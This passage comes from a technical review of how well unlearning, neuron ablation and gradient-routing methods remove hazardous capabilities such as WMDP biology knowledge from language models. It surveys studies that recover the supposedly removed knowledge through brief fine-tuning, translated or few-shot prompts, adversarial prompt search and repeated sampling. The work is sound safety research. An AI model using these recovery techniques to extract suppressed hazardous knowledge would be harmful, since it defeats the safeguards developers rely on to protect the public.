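or 80%. If the same retraining leaves the original model at 65%, Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 58/65, or 89%, so the two measures should not be compared directly.

Interpreting the 80% requires knowing how a data-filtered model responds to the same training. Suppose that model also starts at 30% but reaches only 35%. Then the training itself accounts for about 5 of the 28 points the ablated model gained. The other 23 or so came from something the ablation had left in the weights, so the removal failed.

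If the data-filtered model reaches 55%, the training itself accounts for about 25 points of the ablated model's gain, leaving only 3 unexplained. Those 3 points may be chance, since Deeb and Roger estimate that the sampling error of a single accuracy is up to 5.5 points with 157 questions and two runs. The ablated model would then be close to the standard for real absence, but its developer would have gained little protection, because anyone able to train the model could easily teach it the capability.

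A data-filtered model requires another pretraining run, so most studies use substitutes. They test on facts that are not in the training data, or they train on an unrelated subject.

### Relearning after neuron pruning

The most direct test of neuron ablation has none of these controls. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to find and classify names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

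They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. Pruning lowered DistilBERT's F1 from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two epochs (passes through the training data) and to 0.928 after eight.

The concept returned with a different distribution across the layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's sixth and last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the fourth layer had the largest, 20%. In DistilGPT2, the concentration moved from the sixth layer to the fifth, while in GPT-2 it spread almost evenly across the layers. The pruning itself may explain some of this shift, since it removed more neurons from DistilBERT's last layer than from any other.

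Lo and colleagues also compared the words that activated each neuron most strongly before pruning and after retraining. Neurons that took over place names had often responded to related words before pruning, and the researchers call such neurons "primed". One neuron in DistilBERT's fifth layer originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After retraining, it still responded to those words, but most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The researchers caution that it is unclear how a neuron's old and new concepts are related.

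These results show that a heavily pruned model can relearn a task, but not that the knowledge remained after pruning. The retraining ran for two epochs on the same data as the original fine-tuning, which took only three. A pretrained model that had never been trained on the task might have done as well with the same retraining.

The top-ranked neurons may not have been the right ones in every model either. In DistilGPT2, pruning the top-ranked half lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The study also seems to count the entries of each layer's output as neurons, rather than the hidden units of feed-forward blocks, since it lists some neurons in the embedding layer, which has no feed-forward block.

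*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found similar results in larger models. It pruned Qwen models specialised in mathematics or code, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and found that fine-tuning substantially improved their accuracy. Models that had lost fewer neurons usually recovered further, but the smaller code model did better after losing 10% or 15% of its neurons than after losing 5%.

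Deleting parts of a model can also cause lasting damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that engineers had compressed by deleting whole layers. Its accuracy on simple arithmetic had dropped from 58% to 13%, and it did not recover after further training on nearly 100 billion tokens. The engineers deleted the layers to save memory, not to remove arithmetic. A model with fewer layers can perform fewer sequential steps of computation, so it may have lost the capacity for arithmetic rather than any particular knowledge. Developers therefore have no obvious way to use this kind of damage to remove virology alone.

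### Choosing the training data

Training on the forget set is the most obvious way to bring a capability back, but this may teach the capability anew. Training on related material teaches less, and training on unrelated text should teach almost nothing about the removed subject. If the capability returns after such training, the model must still have had it. Researchers call this kind of recovery benign relearning.

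McKinney, Thudi and colleagues compared all three kinds of data in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026). They tested their own unlearning method, K-FADE, which takes a few large steps that raise the loss on the forget set while changing the model's outputs on the retain set as little as possible. K-FADE, RMU and a third method, ELM, each lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score on WMDP from 64.3% to about 30%.

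The researchers then trained each model for 200 steps, with eight passages per step, on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. Nearly all the lost accuracy returned. Training on Wikipedia alone restored the models unlearned with RMU and ELM to their original scores. K-FADE held up best against training on Wikipedia, but it did not hold up against training on the biology papers. A test that used only Wikipedia would therefore have made K-FADE look much more robust than it is.

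Retraining can restore removed knowledge even when the training data covers something else. Training on five cybersecurity texts restored most of the biology knowledge in one of the models that Dang and colleagues edited. Boglioni and colleagues recovered unlearned personal details by training on questions about other people.

A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights to itself can repeat the unlearning afterwards. McKinney and colleagues did this cheaply by adding the original change in weights to the fine-tuned model:

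new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This lowered the biology score again even after training on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE. The equivalent for ablation would be to zero the same neurons again, but that would not remove an ability that fine-tuning had moved to other neurons.

### Budget, learning rate and trainable weights

The result also depends on how aggressively the tester retrains the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained models on only 50 documents from the forget set, with five passes through them, or about 60 steps, so that the result would reflect how easily knowledge comes back rather than how much computing power they spent. They used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every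 model. A fixed budget is useful for comparing methods, but it cannot show that any of them would withstand a determined attacker.

Retraining with too low a learning rate may leave the unlearning in place, and too high a rate can wreck the model. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and kept the best. They searched more widely when they tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning by adding noise to a model's representations of harmful material. With suitable settings, fine-tuning brought the protected model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original. Someone who tried only one unsuitable rate might have concluded that the protection worked.

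Testers also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes them and adds a small correction to each chosen matrix, which limits the changes it can make. McKinney and colleagues used full fine-tuning, and Ataee and Triantafillou used low-rank corrections. The low-rank method is not always the weaker attack. Deeb and Roger note that TAR, another defence against fine-tuning, is vulnerable to methods that train only a few parameters.

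For ablation, it also matters whether training can revive the deleted parts. If a developer sets a neuron's input weights, output weights and bias to zero, as Pochinkov and Schoots did, its activation is zero for the usual activation functions. The gradient for the output weights is proportional to that activation, and the gradient for the input weights is proportional to the output weights, so both gradients are zero. Ordinary training therefore cannot revive the neuron, and any recovery must come from other parts of the model. If the developer zeroes only the output weights, the neuron still activates on the same inputs as before, and training can start to restore its output at the first step.

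Finally, a tester can report the last result or the best one. Deeb and Roger measured accuracy after each of six epochs and reported the highest. This suits a security test, since an attacker would also keep the best version, but choosing the best of many noisy results inflates the score. That inflation might explain why the model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached 31.2% rather than 25%. Any control model should therefore be tested with the same search over learning rates and epochs as the edited one.

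### Wrecked models that look resistant

A model that has stopped working can pass a retraining test. Ataee and Triantafillou applied the same training to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through different unlearning methods. The table shows results for four of these methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer other answers, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on general subjects.

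| Method | Biology, before retraining (%) | Biology, after (%) | General subjects, before (%) | General subjects, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 |

After gradient ascent, the model was close to chance on every subject, including biology, and retraining hardly helped on any of them. Its resistance to relearning was therefore not specific to biology, although the biology scores alone would suggest that gradient ascent had permanently removed that knowledge.

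A model that does badly on everything after removal may still have the targeted knowledge. Gradient ascent also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on general subjects to about 26%, but the same retraining raised its average score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity by 16.5 points. A different learning rate or more training might have raised the Llama model's score.

The results also show why the share of the lost score that returns is a better measure than the number of points regained. Both the RMU and DPO models regained nearly everything they had lost. DPO had removed much less, so its score rose by only 5.9 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, compared with 27.4 for RMU. That smaller rise could be mistaken for greater robustness.

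Ataee and Triantafillou recommend looking inside the model for signs of general damage. They measure how strongly the loss on a text depends on each weight, and compare the pattern before and after unlearning. On Wikipedia text, the pattern changed by more than 11% in the wrecked Llama models and by at most 2.2% in those that recovered. A more direct check would be to train the edited model on some new, harmless facts. If it cannot learn those either, its failure to relearn biology is weak evidence that the biology is gone.

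### Why recovery is cheap

Most unlearning methods make changes that are easy to reverse, sometimes with only a few dozen training steps. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split Llama 3.1 8B's activations on texts it was meant to forget into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest.

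For each component, they compared the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining:

recovery = (unlearned − retrained) / (unlearned − original)

If a component has a value of 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after retraining, its recovery is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or 87.5%. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes to minor components.

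They explain this by treating the network as approximately linear during training, which gives

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose c σ² is 0.05 for a dominant component. After 60 steps, its recovery is about 95%. A component with a hundredth of the variance would have recovered only 3%. Many texts share the dominant components, so training on one text helps to restore what the model needs for the others. Minor components differ more from text to text, and the training signals along them tend to cancel out.

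This explanation depends on the retraining data sharing their dominant components with the forget set. If general text also shares enough of those components, the explanation could also account for why retraining on Wikipedia articles restored knowledge of biology.

Xiao and colleagues turned this into a method called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it by retraining on T and measuring accuracy on V. The fairest comparisons are between models with similar accuracy before retraining. On WMDP cybersecurity, RMU lowered accuracy to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. With MCU added, the figures were 28.8% and 53.9%, so adding MCU alone made almost no difference.

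It helped more in combination with an existing technique called CIR, which removes dominant components from the weight updates. The researchers compared three versions of this combination on WMDP biology, each of which excluded eight directions from the loss:

- excluding the dominant directions: 22.8% before retraining, 26.4% after
- excluding eight less dominant directions: 22.5% before, 29.3% after
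- excluding eight random directions: 21.6% before, 29.7% after

Excluding the dominant directions gave the best result, as the theory predicts, but by only about three points, which could be partly noise. Most of the robustness came from CIR. Without CIR or MCU, the same unlearning loss left accuracy at 29.9% before retraining and 58.8% after. CIR's contribution still supports the theory, since CIR also steers unlearning away from the dominant components.

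Excluding the dominant directions had a larger advantage on cybersecurity, where the score after retraining was 31.6%, compared with about 37% for the alternatives. However, the alternatives started below 20%, while MCU started at 25.9%, so the models had not forgotten equally. Scores clearly below the 25% expected from guessing can indicate that some knowledge remains, because a model needs some information about the right answer to avoid it.

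These experiments tested unlearning by further training, not ablation. The same explanation may apply to an ablated part that wrote mainly along directions shared by many texts, since other parts could then quickly learn to replace its output.

### Whether enough training teaches anything

Recovery after retraining doesn't show that a capability was still in the weights if the model could have learned it from the retraining data, as any capable model can learn virology from enough virology papers. This is a fair criticism of the experiments by Lo and colleagues, who retrained their models on the whole task. But new learning does not explain how 200 steps on Wikipedia articles restored hazardous biology, or how training on some dates restored others that cannot be worked out from them.

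When the training data contain the removed capability, the fair comparison is with a data-filtered model. An untrained network is a poor substitute because it usually learns more slowly than an edited model relearns, but sometimes learns faster, so slow relearning alone doesn't show that a capability is absent. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted. The longer this fine-tuning lasted, the more steps the network later needed to produce the deleted rules again at nearly their original rate. For rules at the grammar's lowest level, it needed more steps than a network that started from random weights, because it first had to undo the suppression.

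The objection is hardest to answer for skills such as programming, because no one can split them into independent training and test questions. A convincing test then needs a comparison model of the same size, trained from the start on data that leaves out the skill. Both models should be retrained in the same way, with the same search for the best settings, and on several amounts of data. If the edited model does better after 50 exercises but the two perform equally after 5,000, the edit left behind something that made relearning faster, which a test using only 5,000 exercises would have missed.

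## Testing removal by prompting

Most people who use a model through a company's interface cannot retrain it, so for them an ability is gone if no prompt brings it out. A prompting test checks this directly. It also leaves the weights unchanged, whereas retraining can teach a model what it was supposed to have lost. If the model does better than guessing with a prompt that gives no help with the answers, its weights must hold something relevant.

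### What each variation controls for

In a typical test of forgetting, the model gets each question once, in English, with four lettered options. A model can fail such a test and still have the knowledge, so testers vary the prompt.

Testers may put several solved questions before the real one, which shows the model the expected format and makes it more likely to answer. If the solved questions come from an unrelated subject, such as law, they cannot supply any biology. Testers can also rephrase a question as a poem, or replace its technical terms with everyday words, to check whether the forgetting depends on particular wording. Translating the question checks whether the forgetting depends on the language, which matters because the forget set is often in English.

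Asking for an open answer removes the clues in multiple-choice options. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they showed the model no options and measured the probability it assigned to the text of each answer.

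Finally, testers can ask the same question many times, because a model that usually fails may occasionally succeed.

### An early test of two methods

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied such variations to RMU and to LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. They made Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B forget either the WMDP material or biology in general, using Wikipedia articles. They then tried five solved questions from each of 17 other subjects, along with about two dozen ways of rephrasing or translating the questions. These were the results on WMDP biology, in per cent:

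| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | Best prompt | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |

The paper is best known for reporting that simple prompts can raise accuracy more than tenfold. Both increases of that size came from translating questions for the Llama model unlearned with LLMU. Translating them into Hindi raised its biology score from 3.0% to 37.4%, and translating them into Farsi raised its cybersecurity score from 1.0% to 17.8%. Adding solved questions to the prompt had a smaller effect. The largest gain was on the Wikipedia biology task, where five solved chemistry questions raised the same model's score from 11.7% to 39.6%.

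The unlearned models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they left most questions unanswered. The Llama model unlearned with LLMU answered about 5% of the biology questions in English and about 77% in Hindi. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.4% in English and 48.6% in Hindi. Translation therefore raised the score mainly by getting the model to answer. The model still had much of the knowledge, since 48.6% is far above chance.

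The evidence against RMU is weaker. Translation into Hindi doubled the Zephyr model's score, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. Doshi and Stickland's statistical test indicated that the answers were not random, but a model with no knowledge of biology could score 32% by favouring longer options.

Training on general web text brought every model back to about its original score, usually within 100 steps. The best prompt for the Llama model unlearned with LLMU had recovered only about half of the score that the model had lost. Doshi and Stickland conclude that these methods teach the model a filter that makes it refuse but don't remove the information.

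### Later tests

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated many of these variations on eight methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. To separate knowledge from answer format, they also recorded which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, even when the model would have written something else. On this measure, Zephyr with RMU scored between about 26% and 34% on WMDP biology with every prompt. This suggests that many of the earlier gains came from getting models to answer in the right format.

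The exception was ELM, which trains a model to respond as if it knew little about a subject. Putting a passage of meaningless Hindi before each English question raised accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The passage contained no biology, so the knowledge must have come from the weights. Four other methods resisted every prompt but also lowered the models' general scores, so damage to the models may explain part of that resistance.

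Automated searches can find stronger prompts by repeatedly adjusting text until a model outputs information it otherwise would not. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used such a search on a small Llama model that had learned and then unlearned facts about two invented authors. On plain questions, several of the four unlearning methods tested made the model behave almost like one that had never seen those facts. Under the adversarial prompts, between 72.8% and 84.3% of answers leaked information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. But the threshold for a leak was low, and the automatic judge agreed with a manual check on only seven of ten answers. Some prompts also contained part of the target information.

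Plain translations of the same questions leaked only 2.95%, perhaps because the model had learned about these authors only in English. Knowledge from pretraining may be accessible in more languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that a test in one language can overstate forgetting if the information can still be recovered in another.

None of these three evaluations includes a model with ablated neurons, heads or experts, and few studies have tested ablation by prompting. In two earlier examples, Hong and colleagues tried adversarial prompts after ablating weight vectors, and Yang and colleagues tried changed labels after ablating task-recognition heads.

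Ablation may fail differently from a trained filter, which a prompt can avoid triggering. A prompt can make an ablated model rely on parts that the developer did not delete, though it cannot reactivate a deleted neuron. Bandarkar and colleagues' results suggest that the parts a model uses to recall a fact may differ between languages, so a developer who chose what to delete using English text should test other languages too.

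### Recovering knowledge and supplying it

A prompt can also supply the removed knowledge itself, making the model look as if it has recovered it. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has completely lost the concept of a tiger but retains the concepts of cats, stripes and size, which it needs for other animals. Once a prompt defines a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the shared concepts too would damage its knowledge of zebras.

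As with retraining, a data-filtered model serves as the comparison. If the same prompt raises the filtered model's score almost as much as the ablated model's, most of the gain comes from the prompt or from better guessing. If the filtered model's score barely changes, most of the ablated model's gain must come from knowledge left in its weights.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to exclude documents related to biological threats. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well on questions about material missing from their training data, so a high score on such an open-book test is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

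A low open-book score can be evidence of suppression. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text. Models trained this way did badly even when the prompt included the abstract, where a model that merely lacked the knowledge could have found the answer. Many unlearning methods have a similar effect. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), existing methods reduced a Gemma model's performance by 15.5% to 100% on questions where the prompt supplied the forgotten facts. A developer may welcome this effect as an extra safeguard, but it differs from the effect of removing the knowledge.

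It can be harder to tell whether an automatically found prompt supplies knowledge, because such prompts are often unreadable. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, consider a prompt of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 32,000. It can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prompt is long enough to hold the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions, which takes about 1,430 bits at two bits per answer. But the search that produced the prompt used fewer than ten questions, so the prompt could hardly contain the other answers unless the search drew them from the model.

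Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model to search for a prompt. Adding this prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have conveyed some of the answers, or it may have helped the original model use biology it had already learned. Testing the prompt on a data-filtered model would help show which explanation is right.

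The answer format also affects measured accuracy. With one automatically found prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they scored the most probable letter, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Scoring only the letter would have made the prompt appear to recover much more usable knowledge than it did.

### Rare successes

Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. It then gives the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt reveals nothing new. Deployed models often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so unlikely answers sometimes appear.

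Suppose a model gives the removed answer once in 200 tries on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

If a model still shows a capability in 0.5% of independent tries, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing it at least once in ten tries, 39% in 100 and 63% in 200. A 95% chance requires 598 tries. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that the capability is gone, since they rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

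*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a suppressed answer can return. Unlearning may make the first token of the answer improbable but leave the later ones almost certain once the first has appeared, so a model that happens to sample the first token can produce the whole answer.

They measured this on questions about invented authors, drawing 200 answers to each question. If *c* of the 200 reveal the fact, they estimate the chance that at least one of *k* answers would reveal it as

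1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With one leak in 200 and k = 10, this gives 5%. Averaged over all the questions, the chances of a leak, in per cent, were:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Never trained on the authors | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
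| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The 12-point gap between NPO's result and that of the model that had never seen the authors' details is better evidence against NPO than the rise with more answers, which the paper treats as a failure to forget. Even the model that had never seen the details reached 62.2%, presumably because it could guess some of them, such as an author's field, or because the automatic scoring made mistakes.

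RULE-GradDiff, a method from the same paper, has the opposite problem. It repeatedly samples the model and trains it against any answers that leak. The resulting model leaks far less than one that never had the information, which suggests that it has learned to avoid the right answers. That may protect privacy, but it does not match the behavior of a model trained on filtered data.

Repeated sampling makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. Its usefulness to an attacker also depends on whether they can recognise a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. They can run attack code to see whether it works, but may have no safe or cheap way to check a laboratory procedure.

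A company can limit this risk by restricting sampling to the few most probable tokens. When Reisizadeh and colleagues did this, leakage about the invented authors barely rose with more attempts. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the restriction.

### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

If a prompt reliably recovers an ability without teaching it, the ability was never removed. Failed prompts don't prove removal, because another prompt might still work, and the model may hold knowledge that no prompt can reach. RMU withstood every prompt variation that Jang and colleagues tried, and simple classifiers found no meaningful trace of the answers in the model's activations. Yet brief retraining restores most of the biology knowledge that RMU appears to remove.

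Prompt tests can misrank models by how much hazardous knowledge they retain. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions in the prompt, models that had learned from hazardous documents and then undergone circuit breaking scored lower on WMDP biology than models trained without those documents. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly restored the knowledge in the circuit-broken models but did not change the scores of the models trained without the documents.

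## Training a model so that a capability can be cut out

Filtering the training data removes a capability robustly, but a developer who also wants a version with the capability must train a second model. Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of such material, but only 44% of what it flags is actually hazardous biology.

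A developer can instead train one model on all the data, while steering what it learns from the target data into parts they can later delete.

### One expert for each kind of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward block in a transformer with eight experts, one for each of eight sources of text, such as medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. A document's source, rather than a learned router, determined which expert processed it, so the medical expert trained only on medical papers.

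They then disabled one expert at a time in their smallest model and had the others process texts from that expert's source. On average, perplexity on those texts rose from 18.2 to 28.5. A model never trained on the source had a perplexity of 30.6, so disabling the expert removed about 83% of the improvement from training on that source.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model forgets that expert's subject, because the attention blocks and token embeddings are trained on every source. The method also needs a label for every training document, and each expert has to learn ordinary English separately, which is difficult if there is little text on its subject.

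### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the whole network work on every text and control only which parts learn from it. In training, a model predicts the next token and then computes a gradient for each weight, which indicates how changing that weight would affect the error. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text:

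change in θᵢ = −η × mᵢ × gᵢ

Here θᵢ is a weight, gᵢ is its gradient, η is the learning rate and mᵢ is the mask, usually 1 or 0. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.4 and 0.3 on a virology paper, and the learning rate is 0.1. Ordinary training would change them by −0.04 and −0.03. If only the second weight belongs to the removable part, the mask is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so only the second weight changes, by −0.03. Boglioni and colleagues used this principle to store invented profiles in known weights.

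To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers of an untrained model, train it while routing the target data to the new neurons, and then delete those neurons. A very short round of training on retain data repairs some of the general damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model that learned to write children's stories. The target data was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total.

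When they labelled all of the forest stories, gradient routing had no advantage over filtering. The filtered model was the most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories, and gradient routing did only about as well as RMU after a correction for its general loss of quality. When they left some of the forest stories unlabelled, filtering left those stories in the training data, and gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, both before and after retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

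### Absorption

Gradient routing still works when some forest stories are unlabelled, which is surprising because an unlabelled story can change any weight in the model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with an effect they call absorption. Through training on labelled stories, the removable neurons first learn features that are useful for forest stories in general. Those neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so they help to predict it. This reduces the remaining error, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

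Gradient descent may add to this, because the gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation. If a removable neuron has an activation of 3 on an unlabelled story and a general neuron has an activation of 0.5, the same error signal changes the removable neuron's output weights six times as much.

Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled text. DEMix sends an unlabelled forest story to the expert for general text, which then has to learn about forests without the forest expert. When Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix on the same stories, deleting the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories only if every one of them had a label.

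The removable part can absorb more than the developer labelled. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream in 13 layers. After training, the tokens whose output vectors pointed most strongly along that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Their test on hazardous knowledge is less convincing. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts, but by 1.94 on general web text. After a further 32 training steps on web text and 20 on two biology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

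They take the gap as evidence of robust removal. However, the model was trained on many web texts and only two biology texts, so its performance on web text would probably have recovered more even if the ablation had damaged both equally. Comparisons with a model trained on filtered data, or with one that had random neurons deleted, would have made the result easier to interpret.

### Masking weights instead of activations

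Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which are the outputs of neurons and layers. Masking the gradient at a neuron's activation prevents the target data from changing the neuron's input weights, but the data can still change its output weights. The mask also stops the error signal from reaching earlier layers through that neuron, which disrupts the training of weights that should be updated.

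SGTM instead computes every gradient in the usual way and then discards the ones for weights that should not change. It reserves some neurons and attention heads in each layer as the removable part and applies three rules:

- on labelled target text, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the removable part learns
- on text labelled as safe, the removable part is set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without it
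- on unlabelled text, the whole model makes the prediction and learns from it

Shilov and colleagues first used SGTM to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model, they compared its loss on Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, had no label. After ablation, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. With filtering it would have been 100%, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

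Leakage decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These are tiny models, and separating two languages is probably easier than separating dangerous virology from vaccine research.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They turned off all the masking in a trained model and measured the size of the gradients relative to the weights. Spanish text produced larger gradients in the removable part than in the rest, and English text did the opposite. This supports Cloud and colleagues' explanation but doesn't fully account for the low leakage, because the general weights received only slightly smaller gradients from Spanish than from English. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters.

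### Retraining after SGTM

A harder test used a model with 254 million parameters and English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gives each article a single subject, so articles about medicine or chemistry could still contain biology.

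Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles from the training data, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The model trained with SGTM was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one, but it learned general subjects as if it had trained with about 5% less computing power.

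They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had trained on everything:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The collection had about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Undoing SGTM therefore took about two thirds as much biology as the collection contained, while undoing RMU took less than a tenth. The strongest definition of removal requires this comparison with a data-filtered model, using retraining on the target subject itself. SGTM passes this test, and no ablation of an ordinary model has produced comparable evidence.

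The SGTM model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly worse than the filtered models at general subjects when retraining began. To check, Shilov and colleagues also retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. In the later stages of retraining, the SGTM model improved in the same way as the weakly filtered one. So SGTM is still about as robust as filtering, but its small lead over the weak filter could come from its lower general quality.

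The SGTM experiments measured only loss, because models of this size contain too little knowledge for WMDP to be informative. SGTM also would not prevent anyone from supplying the missing biology in a prompt.

### Separate modules for several subjects

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM so that one training run can supply versions with different combinations of restricted subjects. They add a small module for each restricted subject alongside every feed-forward block, which they call the core. The output of the layer is

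y = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + …

where *x* is the input, E₁ is the core, the other terms are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no router, so turning a module off simply removes its term, as deleting a neuron does.

For their main experiments, they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. The core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each module had 640.

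The update rules are looser than SGTM's. On general text, the core always learns, and in a fifth of the batches (the groups of texts used for one training step) a randomly chosen module is also on and learns. This trains the core to work with or without the modules. On virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns from only half. A lower share would separate the subjects better but leave the model less competent at virology.

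The core therefore learns from virology papers, but turning the module off brought the model close to one trained without them. When all the training data was labelled, GRAM roughly matched separate models trained on filtered data, both in the capabilities it kept and in those it removed. GRAM needed one training run instead of the five that five separate models would have needed.

A simpler method did about as well when every text had a label. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general data alone, froze it, and then trained a small set of low-rank corrections, called an adapter, for each restricted subject. A developer with complete labels could use adapters instead of gradient routing.

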